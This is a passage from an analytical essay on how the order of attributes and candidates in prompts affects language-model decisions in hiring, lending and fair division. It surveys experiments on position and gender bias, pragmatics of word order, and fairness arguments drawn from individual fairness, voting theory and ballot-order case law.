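Some prompts list personal attributes so that a model will answer as a person with those attributes might. Researchers use these persona prompts to simulate survey respondents or people who label texts. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) uses a template that gives gender first, then age, ethnicity, education and region.

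*Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes each simulated respondent with 31 attributes in a fixed order: first the person's country, then nine facts such as age, gender and household income, and finally 21 personal values, which come right before the question. The researchers warn that this order may partly explain their results. For example, if values appeared to influence the answers more than age did, one reason could be that they were closer to the question.

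*Demographic Prompting at Scale* (Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim, 2026) shows that the choice of attributes can greatly affect how closely a model's labels match those of human annotators. The study tested five small models with every combination of the available attributes. Agreement was generally highest with one to three attributes, and never highest with the full set. On a test of politeness, adding race lowered a Llama model's chance-corrected agreement from 0.349 to 0.252.

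Testing order as well would require far more prompts. The toxicity test in that study has eight attributes, which can form 255 combinations. Putting the attributes in each combination in every possible order would produce 109,600 versions of the prompt for every text.

A brief search found no study that changes the order of age, gender and ethnicity within a persona. The search did not cover clinical case descriptions, credit files or group differences in flip rates, so tests of these may exist.

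The studies above don't show whether reordering affects some groups more than others. Reddy and colleagues come closest by counting faults for different combinations of attributes. In Llama 3, combinations such as religion, political views and marital status had high counts under MR12. But these counts pool all religions, so they can't show whether reordering changed replies about Muslims more often than replies about Christians.

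A bank could test this directly on its own form. Three fields for job, nationality and age can be arranged in six orders. The bank could create a Brazilian and an Irish version of 100 applicants and run each version ten times in every order, which makes 12,000 runs. Ten runs per order are too few to measure the effect of field order on one applicant, but averaging over 100 applicants cuts the standard error from about 20 percentage points to about 2 for each nationality and about 3 for the difference between them. The bank could then detect a large difference in how field order affects the two groups, but not one of a point or two.

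## Reordering the people being compared

When a model compares people, moving one forward in the prompt moves another back, so an order effect can change which applicant gets a loan. Experiments with CVs and other personal documents have found such effects in most of the models tested, often larger than the effect of gender. The favoured position depends on the model and on how good the candidates are.

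### Pairs of CVs

In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) gave 22 models pairs of CVs for the same profession and asked which candidate better suited a job description. Language models had written the CVs and job descriptions, 10 of each for each of 70 professions. One CV in each pair had a man's name and the other a woman's. The model then saw the same pair in a fresh session with the names swapped, so a stronger CV helped both genders equally. The models made 30,800 choices in total, of which 0.4% were unusable.

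The models chose the woman 56.9% of the time, and all 22 favoured women to a statistically significant degree. They chose whoever came first 63.5% of the time. This preference was statistically significant in 21 models, including reasoning models such as o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. The other, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, favoured whoever came second.

Being listed first instead of second therefore raised a candidate's average chance by 27 percentage points, from 36.5% to 63.5%. Having a woman's name raised it by 13.8 points. Randomness between runs can't explain the 27 points, because it favours neither position.

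The two averages also show how gender and position combined. Let $x$ be the first candidate's chance of winning when she is a woman, and $y$ the first candidate's chance when he is a man. The name swap makes the two arrangements equally common, so

$$\frac{x+y}{2} = 0.635, \qquad \frac{x+(1-y)}{2} = 0.569,$$

which gives $x = 0.704$ and $y = 0.566$:

| | Woman chosen | Man chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Woman listed first | 70.4% | 29.6% |
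| Man listed first | 43.4% | 56.6% |

An auditor who always listed the man first would have concluded that the models favoured men, while one who always listed the woman first would have found a preference for women about three times its actual size.

Rozado reports how often each position won, but not how often reversing the order changed a pair's winner. Only pairs whose winner changes can create a gap between the positions, so at least 27% of pairs would change winner, and possibly many more.

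In another experiment, Rozado replaced the men's names with "Candidate A" and the women's with "Candidate B", and the models chose Candidate A 52.3% of the time. Rozado suggests that the letters may also imply an order. When each label stood for men and women equally often, the models chose both genders at the same rate.

### Favourable and unfavourable decisions

A second study, *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (Rozado, 2026), tested 20 models on a wider range of decisions. In 12 scenarios the chosen person gained something, such as a mortgage, a promotion or an organ transplant, and in the other 12 they lost out, for example through a layoff, an eviction or a deportation. Each pair of documents again appeared twice, with the gender labels swapped the second time, which produced about 24,000 choices for each set of 12 scenarios.

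In the favourable decisions, the models chose the woman 56.4% of the time and the first person 57.2% of the time. (Rozado's text mistakenly calls the remaining 42.8% "male candidates", but they are the people listed second.) By the same calculation as before, a woman listed first won 63.6% of the time and a woman listed second won 49.2%, so an audit that always listed the man first would have found almost no gender difference.

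Position also mattered when the candidates differed in ethnicity, although ethnicity itself had almost no effect. Removing the gender field lowered the share of women chosen to 54.1%, but the names still indicated gender.

In the unfavourable decisions, the order effect was weak or absent, and the models chose men slightly more often than women (51.3%). The lack of a strong order effect is hard to explain if a model tends to name the first person it reads about, because that tendency would apply to layoffs as well as promotions. If being first instead made a person look better, the model would tend to lay off the second person.

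Both tendencies could be at work, reinforcing each other when the chosen person benefits and cancelling out when the chosen person loses. The difference could also come from the documents, since an eviction case describes people less flatteringly than a board nomination does. Rozado did not test either explanation, but other research has found that the favoured position depends on how good the candidates look.

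### Strong and weak candidates

Yin and colleagues tested this with CVs as well as the paint colours described earlier. They had GPT-4o-mini write CVs at four levels of quality for a mechanical engineer, a nurse, a journalist and an estate agent. Three small models then compared pairs of similar quality in both orders. In the August 2025 revision of the study, the models chose the first of two candidates of the same gender this often at temperature 1:

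| Quality of both CVs | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3 Haiku | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 100% | 63% | 82% |
| Good | 23% | 11% | 83% |
| Mediocre | 3% | 1% | 8% |
| Weak | 0% | 0% | 0% |

All three models favoured the first of two excellent candidates and the second of two weak ones. Averaging over the four quality levels would hide much of this pattern. Llama, for example, chose the first candidate 43% of the time overall, which looks almost neutral, but position strongly affected its choices at every level.

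Yin and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that a model may judge each option against a reference point learned in training. This would help the first option if it is above that point and hurt it if it is below. They found the same pattern in a larger model, Claude 4 Sonnet, but only with paint colours. That model chose the first of two very suitable colours 91% of the time and the first of two very unsuitable ones 2% of the time.

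These percentages overstate how often order would decide between two ordinary applicants, because the researchers selected pairs in which neither option won consistently. When they compared options from neighbouring quality levels, the better one won significantly more often than not. Still, in 5 of 12 selected pairs, repeated runs at a higher temperature revealed a fragile preference for one CV, so the order could make a model choose the candidate it otherwise rated lower.

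### Adding a third candidate

Yin and colleagues also gave the models three CVs of similar quality in all six orders. The table shows the percentage of choices that went to the first, second and third positions:

| Quality of all three CVs | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3 Haiku | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 90 / 9 / 1 | 52 / 20 / 28 | 61 / 16 / 23 |
| Good | 8 / 86 / 6 | 29 / 47 / 24 | 48 / 15 / 37 |
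| Mediocre | 2 / 92 / 6 | 6 / 36 / 58 | 9 / 38 / 52 |
| Weak | 3 / 82 / 15 | 2 / 24 / 74 | 3 / 35 / 62 |

The researchers describe a preference for the middle position, which they say has no known parallel in human decisions. With CVs, the evidence comes almost entirely from GPT-4o-mini. Claude 3 Haiku favoured the middle at only one level, where the result was not statistically significant, and Llama never did. GPT-4o-mini also mostly chose the second of two candidates at the same three levels. Because the middle of three candidates is also the second, its preference could be for second place rather than for the middle.

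An older study shows how order can distort a test of another bias. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (Valkanova and Yordanov, 2024) examined the decoy effect, in which a weaker third option makes one of the other two, the target, look better. The prompts were meant to give the target candidate an even chance of being chosen when there was no decoy. But GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave the target very different chances depending on the order of the three candidates, and GPT-4's were often close to 0 or 1. In one order for a nursing job, the target's chance rose from nearly 0 without the decoy to nearly 1 with it. A tester who used only that order would have greatly overestimated the typical effect of a decoy.

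### When order hides gender bias

In Yin and colleagues' comparisons, a model's favoured position at each quality level is the one it chose more often when both candidates had the same gender. When comparing a man with a woman, GPT-4o-mini chose the candidate in its favoured position 92.8% of the time, almost as often as in same-gender pairs (93.6%). Claude 3 Haiku did so in 84.3% of mixed pairs. The paper gives two figures for Llama, 72.3% and 86.5%, and its results for the four quality levels support the higher one.

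When order affects the choice this strongly, gender can have little influence. For weak CVs, GPT-4o-mini always chose the second candidate. Because the design put men and women second equally often, each gender was chosen exactly half the time. A counterbalanced audit would have recorded perfect parity, but that result does not show how the model would treat men and women if order had less influence.

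Gender had more influence when the effect of position was weaker. With good CVs, GPT-4o-mini chose a woman listed first 40.6% of the time and a man listed first 6.2% of the time. Gender outweighed position in only one case, when Claude 3 Haiku compared the best CVs. It chose a woman listed first 75.8% of the time and a man listed first 33.6% of the time.

Individual names also affected choices. Claude 3 Haiku chose "Christopher Taylor" over "Andrew Harris" in 82 of 128 comparisons, although the researchers had picked names that signalled the same gender and ethnicity. Auditors who use only a few names for each group could therefore misread a preference for one name as a preference for a group.

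### Dividing goods between people

A model can also divide several goods among people instead of choosing one person. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, told GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B how much each person valued each good, then asked for the fairest division. They took ten problems from an earlier questionnaire for human participants and ran each one 100 times per model. They report that the answers were sensitive to the order in which the prompt listed the people or the goods.

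A fair division should be equivariant, so that Ana receives the same goods whether her name comes before or after Tom's. One of the paper's examples, with names added here, shows how this could fail:

| | Good 1 | Good 2 | Good 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to Ana | 45 | 20 | 35 |
| Value to Tom | 35 | 40 | 25 |

Suppose the two take turns and each picks the remaining good they value most. If Ana goes first, she takes good 1, Tom takes good 2, and Ana gets good 3. Ana's share is worth 80 to her, and Tom's is worth 40 to him. If Tom goes first, he ends up with goods 2 and 3, so Ana's share is worth 45 to her and Tom's is worth 65 to him.

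Each division meets a recognised standard. The first has the highest total value (120), while the second gives the worse-off person as much as possible (45). Either answer is defensible, so someone who saw only one order of the list would have no reason to suspect that the order had determined who got the third item.

Hosseini and Khanna found that the models' explanations often described handing out goods one at a time to people who valued them highly. The order of the list could affect the result of such a procedure, but Hosseini and Khanna did not test whether the procedure caused the order effects.

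### Scoring each person separately

Scoring applicants one at a time avoids placing one before another. In Rozado's CV study, the models also rated each CV on its own from 1 to 10. Women, whom the models had clearly preferred in paired choices, received slightly higher average ratings, but the difference was negligible (0.09 standard deviations) and not significant for any single model.

The answer format could explain part of this. Suppose a model values Ana at 8.2 and Tom at 8.1. If it has to choose, it may pick Ana every time, but if it has to give a whole number, it rates both of them 8. Near-equal ratings can hide a small but consistent preference. Whole-number ratings also produce ties, which software may break by list order.

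Other studies show that separate scoring does not guarantee equal treatment. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick, on CVs without names. The researchers added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies that people in Singapore associate with different ethnic groups and genders. The models either compared each altered CV with the original or scored every CV separately out of 100.

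The gap between the most and least successful groups averaged 6.5 percentage points in the share of comparisons won and, with separate scoring, 6.3 points in the share of jobs in which a group reached the top score. These are different outcomes, so the similar figures don't show that the bias was equally strong, but separate scoring clearly did not remove it. On average, a group reached the top score in only about 30% of jobs, even though every CV for a given job listed the same qualifications. Small differences in score could therefore keep someone off a shortlist. Tan and colleagues ran each comparison in both orders and averaged the results, so these figures don't show how much order mattered.

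In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) had five mostly older models estimate a salary for one CV at a time. They created a male and a female version of each of 2,484 public CVs, keeping the work history, education and skills the same. Estimates for the male versions were 0.98% to 2.82% higher on average, depending on the model and on whether it was asked to act as an ordinary or a senior recruiter.

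The two versions also described the candidates differently, for example as "technical" or "understanding". When Keita and colleagues made these descriptions identical in a smaller test, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the salary estimate in three of four models that played an ordinary recruiter. So models can favour men on salary when they score candidates separately, even though the models in Rozado's study favoured women when choosing between two candidates.

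Separate scoring also does not remove the effect of order within one person's description. In an experiment in *On Psychology of AI* (2025), models separately rated the candidates in 200 pairs from 1 to 5. Both candidates in a pair were described with the same adjectives, but in different orders. When the ratings differed, all the models favoured the candidate whose negative traits came first. This suggests a recency effect, since that candidate's positive traits were closest to the end. Scoring Ana alone would protect her from the effect of Tom's position, but a form that lists her missed payment last could still lower her score.

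### From matched pairs to real applicants

Most of these experiments used closely matched candidates, for whom order can influence the choice most. They don't show how much better Ana would have to be to be chosen in either position. Rozado argues that matched pairs are still realistic for the last stage of hiring, when employers often choose between finalists of similar quality.

Most of the experiments also required the model to pick a single winner. An employer could instead let it declare a tie, as Tan and colleagues did, or ask it to rank a long list of applicants. Results for pairs may not carry over to a long list. For example, GPT-4o-mini mostly chose the second of two weak CVs and also the second of three. The results for pairs alone could not have shown whether it favoured second place or last place.

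Language models wrote the CVs in both the Rozado and Yin experiments. Real CVs vary more in length, layout and writing style, which could strengthen or weaken the effect of order. Keita and colleagues started from existing CVs but did not test the order of candidates.

The choice of models also limits these findings. Those in Rozado's CV study date mostly from 2024 and early 2025, and Yin and colleagues tested CVs only on small models. More capable models were less sensitive to order in Paruchuri and colleagues' tests. The same may be true when models compare people, but those tests don't show how large the remaining effect would be.

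None of these experiments examined a hiring or lending system in use. Rozado notes that companies already use language models to analyse CVs and that some advertise "bias-free evaluations". The effect in such a system would depend on its prompt, how it arranges applicants and whether it asks for a choice or a score.

An employer could check its own system by running 400 pairs of past applicants, each pair in a random order, and counting how often the system chose the first applicant. The standard error would be 2.5 percentage points, so a result of 57% would be clearly different from an even split. The employer should also count strong and weak pairs separately, because a preference for the first applicant in strong pairs could cancel out a preference for the second in weak pairs.

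## When two orders do not mean the same

An order effect is a fault only if both versions of the prompt mean the same thing. Reordering Ana's bracketed attributes probably doesn't change their meaning, but reordering ordinary prose can, because the order of words and sentences also conveys information. A model that answers differently in such a case may be responding appropriately to the change in meaning.

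### Sequence and emphasis

"She resigned and was accused of fraud" suggests the accusation came after the resignation. "She was accused of fraud and resigned" suggests the accusation came first and was the reason she left. An employer could reasonably react differently to the two sentences.

In logic, "P and Q" is equivalent to "Q and P". The philosopher Peter Strawson argued in 1952 that the English "and" differs because the order of events is part of its meaning. Bianchi (2013), in *Implicating*, discusses his example, "He went to bed and took off his trousers", which would be an odd thing to say about a man who undressed first.

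Paul Grice explained the sequence without changing the meaning of "and". In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), he argued that people generally cooperate in conversation and expect each other to follow certain maxims, including "Be orderly". A listener who assumes that the speaker is following this maxim can infer that the event mentioned first happened first. Grice called this kind of inference an implicature. According to Wilson and Sperber's *Pragmatics and time* (1998), he pointed out that it also arises without "and". "She resigned. She was accused of fraud." suggests the same sequence, so a tester can't avoid the problem by splitting a prompt into short sentences.

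The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* notes that a speaker can cancel an implicature without contradiction, for example by adding "but not in that order". On Grice's account, the two sentences about the resignation are therefore true in the same circumstances and differ only in what they suggest.

Wilson and Sperber reject the view that order affects only what a speaker suggests, drawing on an objection by L. J. Cohen. Someone might complain that parties always go one of two ways: either they get drunk and nobody talks to them, or nobody talks to them and they get drunk. On the rejected view, these alternatives would be identical. Wilson and Sperber conclude that listeners infer the sequence, but that it becomes part of what the speaker states. If they are right, reordering a true sentence can make it false. Whether the sequence is stated or only suggested, the two versions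 give a reader different information, so they are unsuitable for testing permutation invariance.

Not every pair of sentences works this way. In "The glass broke. John dropped it.", the second sentence explains the first, so readers understand that the event mentioned last happened first. *The pragmatics of sentential coordination with and* (Blakemore and Carston, 2005) gives the example "Paul is a linguist and he can't spell", where the order makes no difference. It also mentions a woman who "did her BA in London" and "did her A-levels in Leeds". Readers who know that A-levels come before university will ignore the order of the clauses. Since readers rely on what they know about events, a tester has to judge each pair separately.

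The statements about Ana's income and her missed card payment can change places without changing the meaning, because they don't describe a sequence of events. But "Ana lost her job. Ana missed a payment." suggests that she missed the payment because she had lost her income. The reverse order could mean that she was already missing payments while she had a job. Dates solve this problem. If the text says that Ana lost her job in March and missed the payment in May, the sequence is clear in either order.

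Order can also change emphasis. "Ana is reliable but new to the job" sounds like a reservation, while "Ana is new to the job but reliable" sounds like a recommendation, although both contain the same facts.

### What a modifier describes

Moving a word can change what it applies to. Reddy and colleagues' rule MR10 rearranges the context around an attribute. Their example sentence is about "a dedicated teacher" who has worked in low-income neighbourhoods for more than ten years and receives an award. The rearranged version describes "a teacher dedicated to working in low-income neighborhoods for over a decade".

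The original sentence describes a teacher who is dedicated in general, while the second describes one who is dedicated specifically to working in poor areas. The second also leaves unclear whether the teacher has worked there "for over a decade", since the phrase could describe how long the commitment has lasted. A model could reasonably change its tone in response to a different description, but MR10 would count that change as a fairness fault.

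The researchers' method of developing rules may have made such problems more likely. They devised most of the rules themselves and refined them according to how well they exposed faults in pilot experiments. Rules that change a prompt's meaning tend to change the reply, so this process favours them over rules that preserve the meaning. The paper reports no check by human readers that the pairs were equivalent. However, the teacher sentence is only an illustration, not one of the conversational questions in the main test, so it doesn't show how often the meaning changed there.

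The same thing could happen in a loan application. "Ana has worked at the hospital for six years and earns €3,000 a month" gives only her current income. "For six years, Ana has worked at the hospital and earned €3,000 a month" means that her income has been steady, which a lender would want to know.

### Conventional word order

Some word orders sound wrong even when the meaning is clear. English speakers say "two fluffy dogs" rather than "fluffy two dogs". "Fluffy" describes the dogs and "two" counts the fluffy dogs, so the word that applies to the larger unit stands further from the noun.

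Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026), in *Language Models Generalize to Human-like Word Order Preferences*, tested whether models can learn this without seeing examples. In a training text of 100 million tokens, they rewrote phrases with several such modifiers so that each noun had at most one. Small models trained on this text still gave the normal order a higher probability in 70% to 76% of 150 test pairs. An unusual order can therefore affect even a model that has never seen the normal one.

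The order of adjectives is more flexible. "Large wooden box" sounds more natural than "wooden large box", but both are acceptable. Jumelet, Bylinina and colleagues (2024), in *Black Big Boxes*, review many explanations, including that size comes before colour and that shorter or more subjective adjectives come first. The best combinations of these factors explain only about 71% of people's preferences. Speakers can also reverse the usual order to emphasise a contrast, for example when they want a wooden large box and not a plastic one.

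Language models largely share these preferences about adjective order. Jumelet and colleagues took 9,396 sentences with two adjectives before a noun and swapped the adjectives, so that "a full athletic scholarship" became "an athletic full scholarship". The largest model in their main test preferred the original order in 91.7% of cases, and four newer models did so in 89% to 91%. Choosing whichever order was more common in the training text picked the original in 86.8% of cases, so much of the preference reflects familiarity.

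This makes reordered phrases like Reddy and colleagues' "elderly, Japanese, talented chef" harder to interpret. The facts are the same, but a reader might take the odd order as a contrast with other talented chefs. A model's reply could also change because the phrase is unusual rather than because age or nationality has become more prominent. A tester could estimate the effect of awkward phrasing by making similar swaps without sensitive attributes, such as "wooden large table", and comparing the results.

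### Person-first and identity-first wording

Word order can also carry social meaning. "Person with autism" is person-first wording, and "autistic person" is identity-first. Supporters of person-first wording want to put someone's humanity before their disability. Critics reply that people don't use such wording for race or religion, and that separating a disability from the person implies the disability is undesirable.

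Preferences vary between groups. *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025) cites research in which 87% of autistic American adults preferred identity-first wording. In *Alexithymia, Inner Thinking Patterns, and Perceptions of Mental Health Therapy Strategies*, which offered 269 autistic adults more options, 42.2% preferred "autistic person", 28.9% "person on the autism spectrum" and 16.0% "person with autism". Most Dutch-speaking autistic adults prefer person-first wording, according to *From diagnosis to dialogue*. A reader may therefore learn something about the writer from the choice, even though it adds nothing about the person's condition.

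It is less clear whether the wording changes how people judge the person. Spilfogel, Teunissen and Kamenetsky (2026), in *Person-First or Identity-First*, showed 238 young adults sentences such as "An anxious person stirs a pot" or "A person who is anxious stirs a pot". The participants rated how important the characteristic was to who the person is, and the wording made no significant difference to their ratings.

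Schumann and Zohny (2025), in *Does attitude importance moderate the effects of person-first language?*, found that person-first wording had different effects depending on the group described. Participants had fewer negative feelings about "people who have committed a violent crime" than about "violent criminals". But with person-first wording, they held fewer positive stereotypes about people with a physical disability, and dehumanised them more, than with "the physically disabled".

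These labels differ in more than word order, since "criminals" turns something people did into a name for what they are. Spilfogel and colleagues used sentences that are closer to a pure reordering, which may be why they found no effect. The two studies also measured different judgements, so they don't settle the question.

Whether two wordings are equivalent depends on what the model has to produce. "Autistic person" and "person with autism" give a bank the same facts, so its decision should be the same. In conversation, a model could reasonably adopt the user's term and adjust its tone to match. This complicates tests like Reddy and colleagues', which compare the tone of conversational replies.

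### Sets, descriptions and sequences

These cases suggest sorting the contents of a prompt into three classes:

| Content | Examples | Effect of reordering on meaning | What a tester should expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| True sets | Fields in a database; applications considered at the same time | None | No change beyond the noise baseline |
| Loosely ordered descriptions | A character reference; a sentence with several adjectives | Often changes emphasis or naturalness, sometimes the facts | The same decision, if the facts are the same |
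| Ordered material | A case history; ranked instructions | Changes the facts or the task | A different answer where the new order calls for one |

A model that ignores order makes mistakes when the order affects the meaning. "The patient took the antibiotic and developed a rash" suggests an allergy, while "The patient developed a rash and took the antibiotic" suggests that the drug was a treatment. A doctor would want a model to respond differently to these two sentences.

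Changing the order of ranked instructions also changes their meaning. Suppose Tom earns €100 more than Ana, but only Ana has savings. If a bank tells the model to compare loan applicants by income first and to consider savings only if their incomes are equal, Tom gets the loan. If the bank reverses the two criteria, Ana gets it.

The same material can belong to different classes depending on its purpose. Two loan applications are a set if the bank considers everything that arrives by a deadline, but a queue if it lends first-come, first-served. Search results are a set if their order is arbitrary, but a ranked list if their order indicates likely relevance. Some of the changes in answers that Paruchuri and colleagues found when they reordered ranked search results may therefore have been reasonable.

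An item in an unordered set can have contents whose order matters. The fields in Ana's credit file can appear in any order, but one of them might list her last three payments as "on time, on time, late". Changing this to "late, on time, on time" moves her late payment further into the past. A tester should move the whole field without reordering its contents.

### Checking that two prompts are equivalent

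A quick check, adapted from an example in Wilson and Sperber, is to put the two versions into the sentence "It is not that A, but that B" and see whether the result makes sense. "It is not that she resigned and was accused, but that she was accused and resigned" makes sense, so the versions differ in meaning. "It is not that Ana is a nurse and Brazilian, but that she is Brazilian and a nurse" is absurd, which suggests that the versions are equivalent. This check can miss changes in emphasis.

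Another check is to cancel any implicature of sequence by adding "These statements are in no particular order" to both versions and running them again. If the order effect disappears, the model may have been inferring a sequence from the text. If it remains, position bias is a more likely explanation, although the model might also have ignored the note.

Independent human readers can provide stronger evidence. One group reads the original and another the reordered version, and both answer the same factual questions, such as which event happened first or how long Ana has earned her current salary. Different answers suggest the meaning has changed. A third group can compare the versions side by side and say whether one could be true while the other is false. The tester should decide which pairs to exclude before running the model, so the model's answers can't influence the choice.

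People show order effects too, which weakens this approach. Richardson and colleagues cite a 1997 study by Girotto and colleagues on how people reason from the same premises in different orders. They note that changing the order can lead people to different conclusions and often prevents fallacies, as it did for many of the models they tested. Readers who make a mistake with one order but not the other might report that the two prompts differ in meaning. The tester would then exclude a valid pair and overlook a fault that the model shares with people.

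Adding readers helps only if most of them are right. If five independent readers each have an 80% chance of judging a pair correctly, the majority will be right 94% of the time. If each has only a 40% chance, the majority will be right 32% of the time, and with 25 readers this falls to 15%. Mistakes this widespread do occur, as in one card problem that Richardson and colleagues describe, where 60% of people accepted a conclusion that did not follow.

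When testers ask readers whether two orders mean the same, questions about facts, such as "Which happened first?", are safer than questions about decisions. The answer to "Should Ana get the loan?" also depends on the reader's own order bias. For formal logic problems, a tester can prove that the two orders of the premises are equivalent without asking readers.

Human decisions are still a useful comparison. If reordering an application changes the loan officers' decisions at a bank in 5% of cases and its model's decisions in 15%, the model is less consistent than the officers. Equal rates would not show that either was right to let the order affect the decision. The officers also need a noise baseline, because someone who reads the same application twice may decide differently the second time.

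## The argument that order invariance is a fairness requirement

A model that decides Ana's loan differently when her form lists the same facts in another order is unreliable. Calling it unfair is a stronger claim, and it needs an argument. The most direct one starts from individual fairness:

1. People who are alike for the purpose of a decision should have the same chance of each outcome.
2. Rearranging the facts about a person, or the people in a list, changes nothing that matters for the decision.
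3. Each person should therefore have the same chance of each outcome in every arrangement.
4. The model's output determines these chances.
5. The output should therefore be invariant to order when it is a verdict on one person, and equivariant when it is a choice between people.

The claim that order is irrelevant is false for some prompts, such as those whose order conveys a sequence of events. Where the claim is true, critics can still deny that treating similar people differently always wrongs them, or that the duty to treat them alike falls on the model rather than on the bank that uses it.

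### Deriving the requirement from individual fairness

The condition that Dwork and colleagues proposed is

$$D(M(x), M(y)) \le d(x, y),$$

where $d(x, y)$ is how much two people differ for the purpose of the task, $M(x)$ is the probability distribution over outcomes for person $x$, and $D$ is a distance between distributions. Let $x$ be Ana's prompt and $y$ the same prompt in another order. If the order is irrelevant, $d(x, y) = 0$, so $D$ must be zero too. Dwork and colleagues consider two versions of $D$, total variation distance and a measure based on ratios of probabilities. Both are zero only when the two distributions are identical, which is the definition of permutation invariance.

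In the earlier example with three statements, Ana's chance of approval was 0.62 in one order and 0.41 in another. The total variation distance is 0.21, but the condition requires it to be zero.

This derivation avoids the hardest part of the original proposal, deciding how similar two people are. It requires only that $d$ be zero between two arrangements of the same facts, so people don't have to agree on how much a missed payment matters.

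But Dwork and colleagues define $x$ and $y$ as real people, and not as the many possible ways of encoding them. There is only one Ana, so $M(\text{Ana})$ has to be a single distribution, and its value depends on how the bank chooses the order:

- If the bank puts everyone's statements in the order that gives Ana 0.62, her chance is 0.62, and an identical applicant has the same chance.
- If the bank draws one of the six orders at random for each applicant, Ana's chance is the average, 0.54, and so is an identical applicant's.
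- If the order depends on which clerk typed the form, Ana might have a chance of 0.62 and an identical applicant 0.41.

Only the last procedure treats identical applicants differently, so the condition on people supports a requirement on the bank's whole procedure, including its choice of order. The stricter requirement on the model follows only if we extend the condition from people to prompts. A fixed order isn't always safe, though. Putting nationality first produced a 12-point gap between Brazilian and Irish Ana in the earlier example, while putting it last produced a 2-point gap.

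When people compete, a uniform order can't solve the problem, because somebody has to come first. Suppose Ana and Tom are equally creditworthy, Ana is listed first, and the model picks the first applicant 57.2% of the time. Ana's chance is then 57.2% and Tom's is 42.8%, a distance of 0.144 between two people the bank regards as alike. Dwork and colleagues classify people one at a time, so applying their condition here requires the extra assumption that the set of rivals stays the same while their order changes.

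In 2024, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, including Dwork, called order dependency a fairness concern. Their broader worry was decision systems that respond to things unrelated to the operator's goals.

### Anonymity and neutrality in voting

Voting theory has used similar conditions since 1952, when the mathematician Kenneth May characterised majority rule. Suppose each voter chooses between Ana and Tom. Write +1 for a vote for Ana, −1 for a vote for Tom and 0 for an abstention, and let $f$ be the result on the same scale, with 0 for a tie. Two of May's conditions are

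$$f(v_{\pi(1)}, \ldots, v_{\pi(n)}) = f(v_1, \ldots, v_n), \qquad f(-v_1, \ldots, -v_n) = -f(v_1, \ldots, v_n).$$

The equation on the left expresses anonymity, a form of permutation invariance in which shuffling the votes among the voters leaves the result unchanged. The equation on the right expresses neutrality, a form of equivariance in which the winner switches if every voter switches between Ana and Tom. May proved that majority rule is the only rule for two candidates that meets both conditions, always gives a result (possibly a tie), and lets a single vote break a tie.

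Anonymity and neutrality together make some ties unavoidable. If one person votes for Ana and one for Tom, swapping the candidates turns the votes (+1, −1) into (−1, +1). Neutrality then requires the result to reverse. But these are the same votes in another order, so anonymity requires the result to stay the same, which is possible only if it is a tie.

A model faces the same constraint when it compares two applications that are identical word for word, because swapping them leaves the prompt unchanged. If the model must name a winner and picks the first with probability $p$, equivariance requires $p = 1 - p$, so $p$ must be 0.5. A model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt can't meet this requirement, so it must either choose at random or be allowed to declare a tie.

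May's theorem shows what follows from its conditions, not that everyone should accept them. Many assemblies deliberately depart from neutrality to protect settled rules, for example by requiring a two-thirds majority to change a constitution. An employer would need a comparable reason to favour whoever comes first in a file.

### Legal challenges to ballot order

May's conditions govern how officials count votes. Voters can still favour the first name on the ballot, and American courts have had to decide whether the state may give that advantage to particular candidates.

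The MIT Election Lab's *Ballot order effects* reviews the evidence that candidates benefit from being listed first. Marc Meredith and Yuval Salant found that candidates for city councils and school boards in California won four to five percentage points more often when they were listed first. Other results are mixed. Daniel Ho and Kosuke Imai found that order affected only minor-party candidates in California's statewide general elections, but affected a wider range of candidates in primaries. In Rozado's favourable decisions, being listed first instead of second raised a person's chance of being chosen by 14.4 points. This figure is not exactly comparable with the election results, because elections can have many candidates of unequal strength.

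California used to list incumbents first on ballots. In *Gould v. Grubb* (1975), its Supreme Court recognised the advantage of the top position and held that it was unconstitutional to give it to incumbents or assign it alphabetically. The court required a process that gave every candidate an equal chance of being listed first. Officials now draw the 26 letters at random and list the candidates in that order.

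In *Nelson v. Warner* (2021), the Fourth Circuit reached the opposite result. A West Virginia law gives first place on the ballot to the party whose presidential candidate last won the state, which has meant the Republicans since the 2000 election. The challengers' expert put the advantage of first place at 2.94% of the vote and concluded that reversing the order would have changed at least 105 election results between 1960 and 2018. The state's expert put the advantage at 1.606%, at which 64 of those results would still have changed. The trial judge struck the law down, but the appeals court reversed by two votes to one. It held that the rule was neutral, that it burdened candidates modestly at most, and that efficient elections and less voter confusion justified it.

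In Florida, a federal trial judge rejected a similar rule because it "takes a side in partisan elections", The Fulcrum reported. The Eleventh Circuit, another federal appeals court, then threw out the challenge without endorsing the rule. It held that an average partisan advantage was not enough of an injury to let the challengers sue, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution.

A job applicant could face the same difficulty, since an average advantage for first place doesn't prove that any particular applicant lost a job because of it. But an employer can rerun a comparison with the applicants in the other order, which can't be done with an election, and can repeat it as many times as it takes to estimate each applicant's chance of being chosen.

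Political favour can also determine the order. News From The States reported that a federal judge found that a New Jersey ballot design likely violated the rights of candidates not backed by county party organisations. An employer who always lists referred applicants first would be doing something similar, perhaps without knowing that listing them first improves their chances with the model.

These cases are precedents for different requirements. The California court demanded an equal chance at the better ballot position, while the Fourth Circuit accepted a uniform rule that kept giving it to one party. Neither required position to have no effect, because a state can't change how voters read a ballot. An employer, however, can change its model or prompt. It also has a weaker case for a fixed order, because a consistent layout helps voters find their party but has no obvious benefit for software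 reading a list of applicants.

### Arbitrary treatment and discrimination

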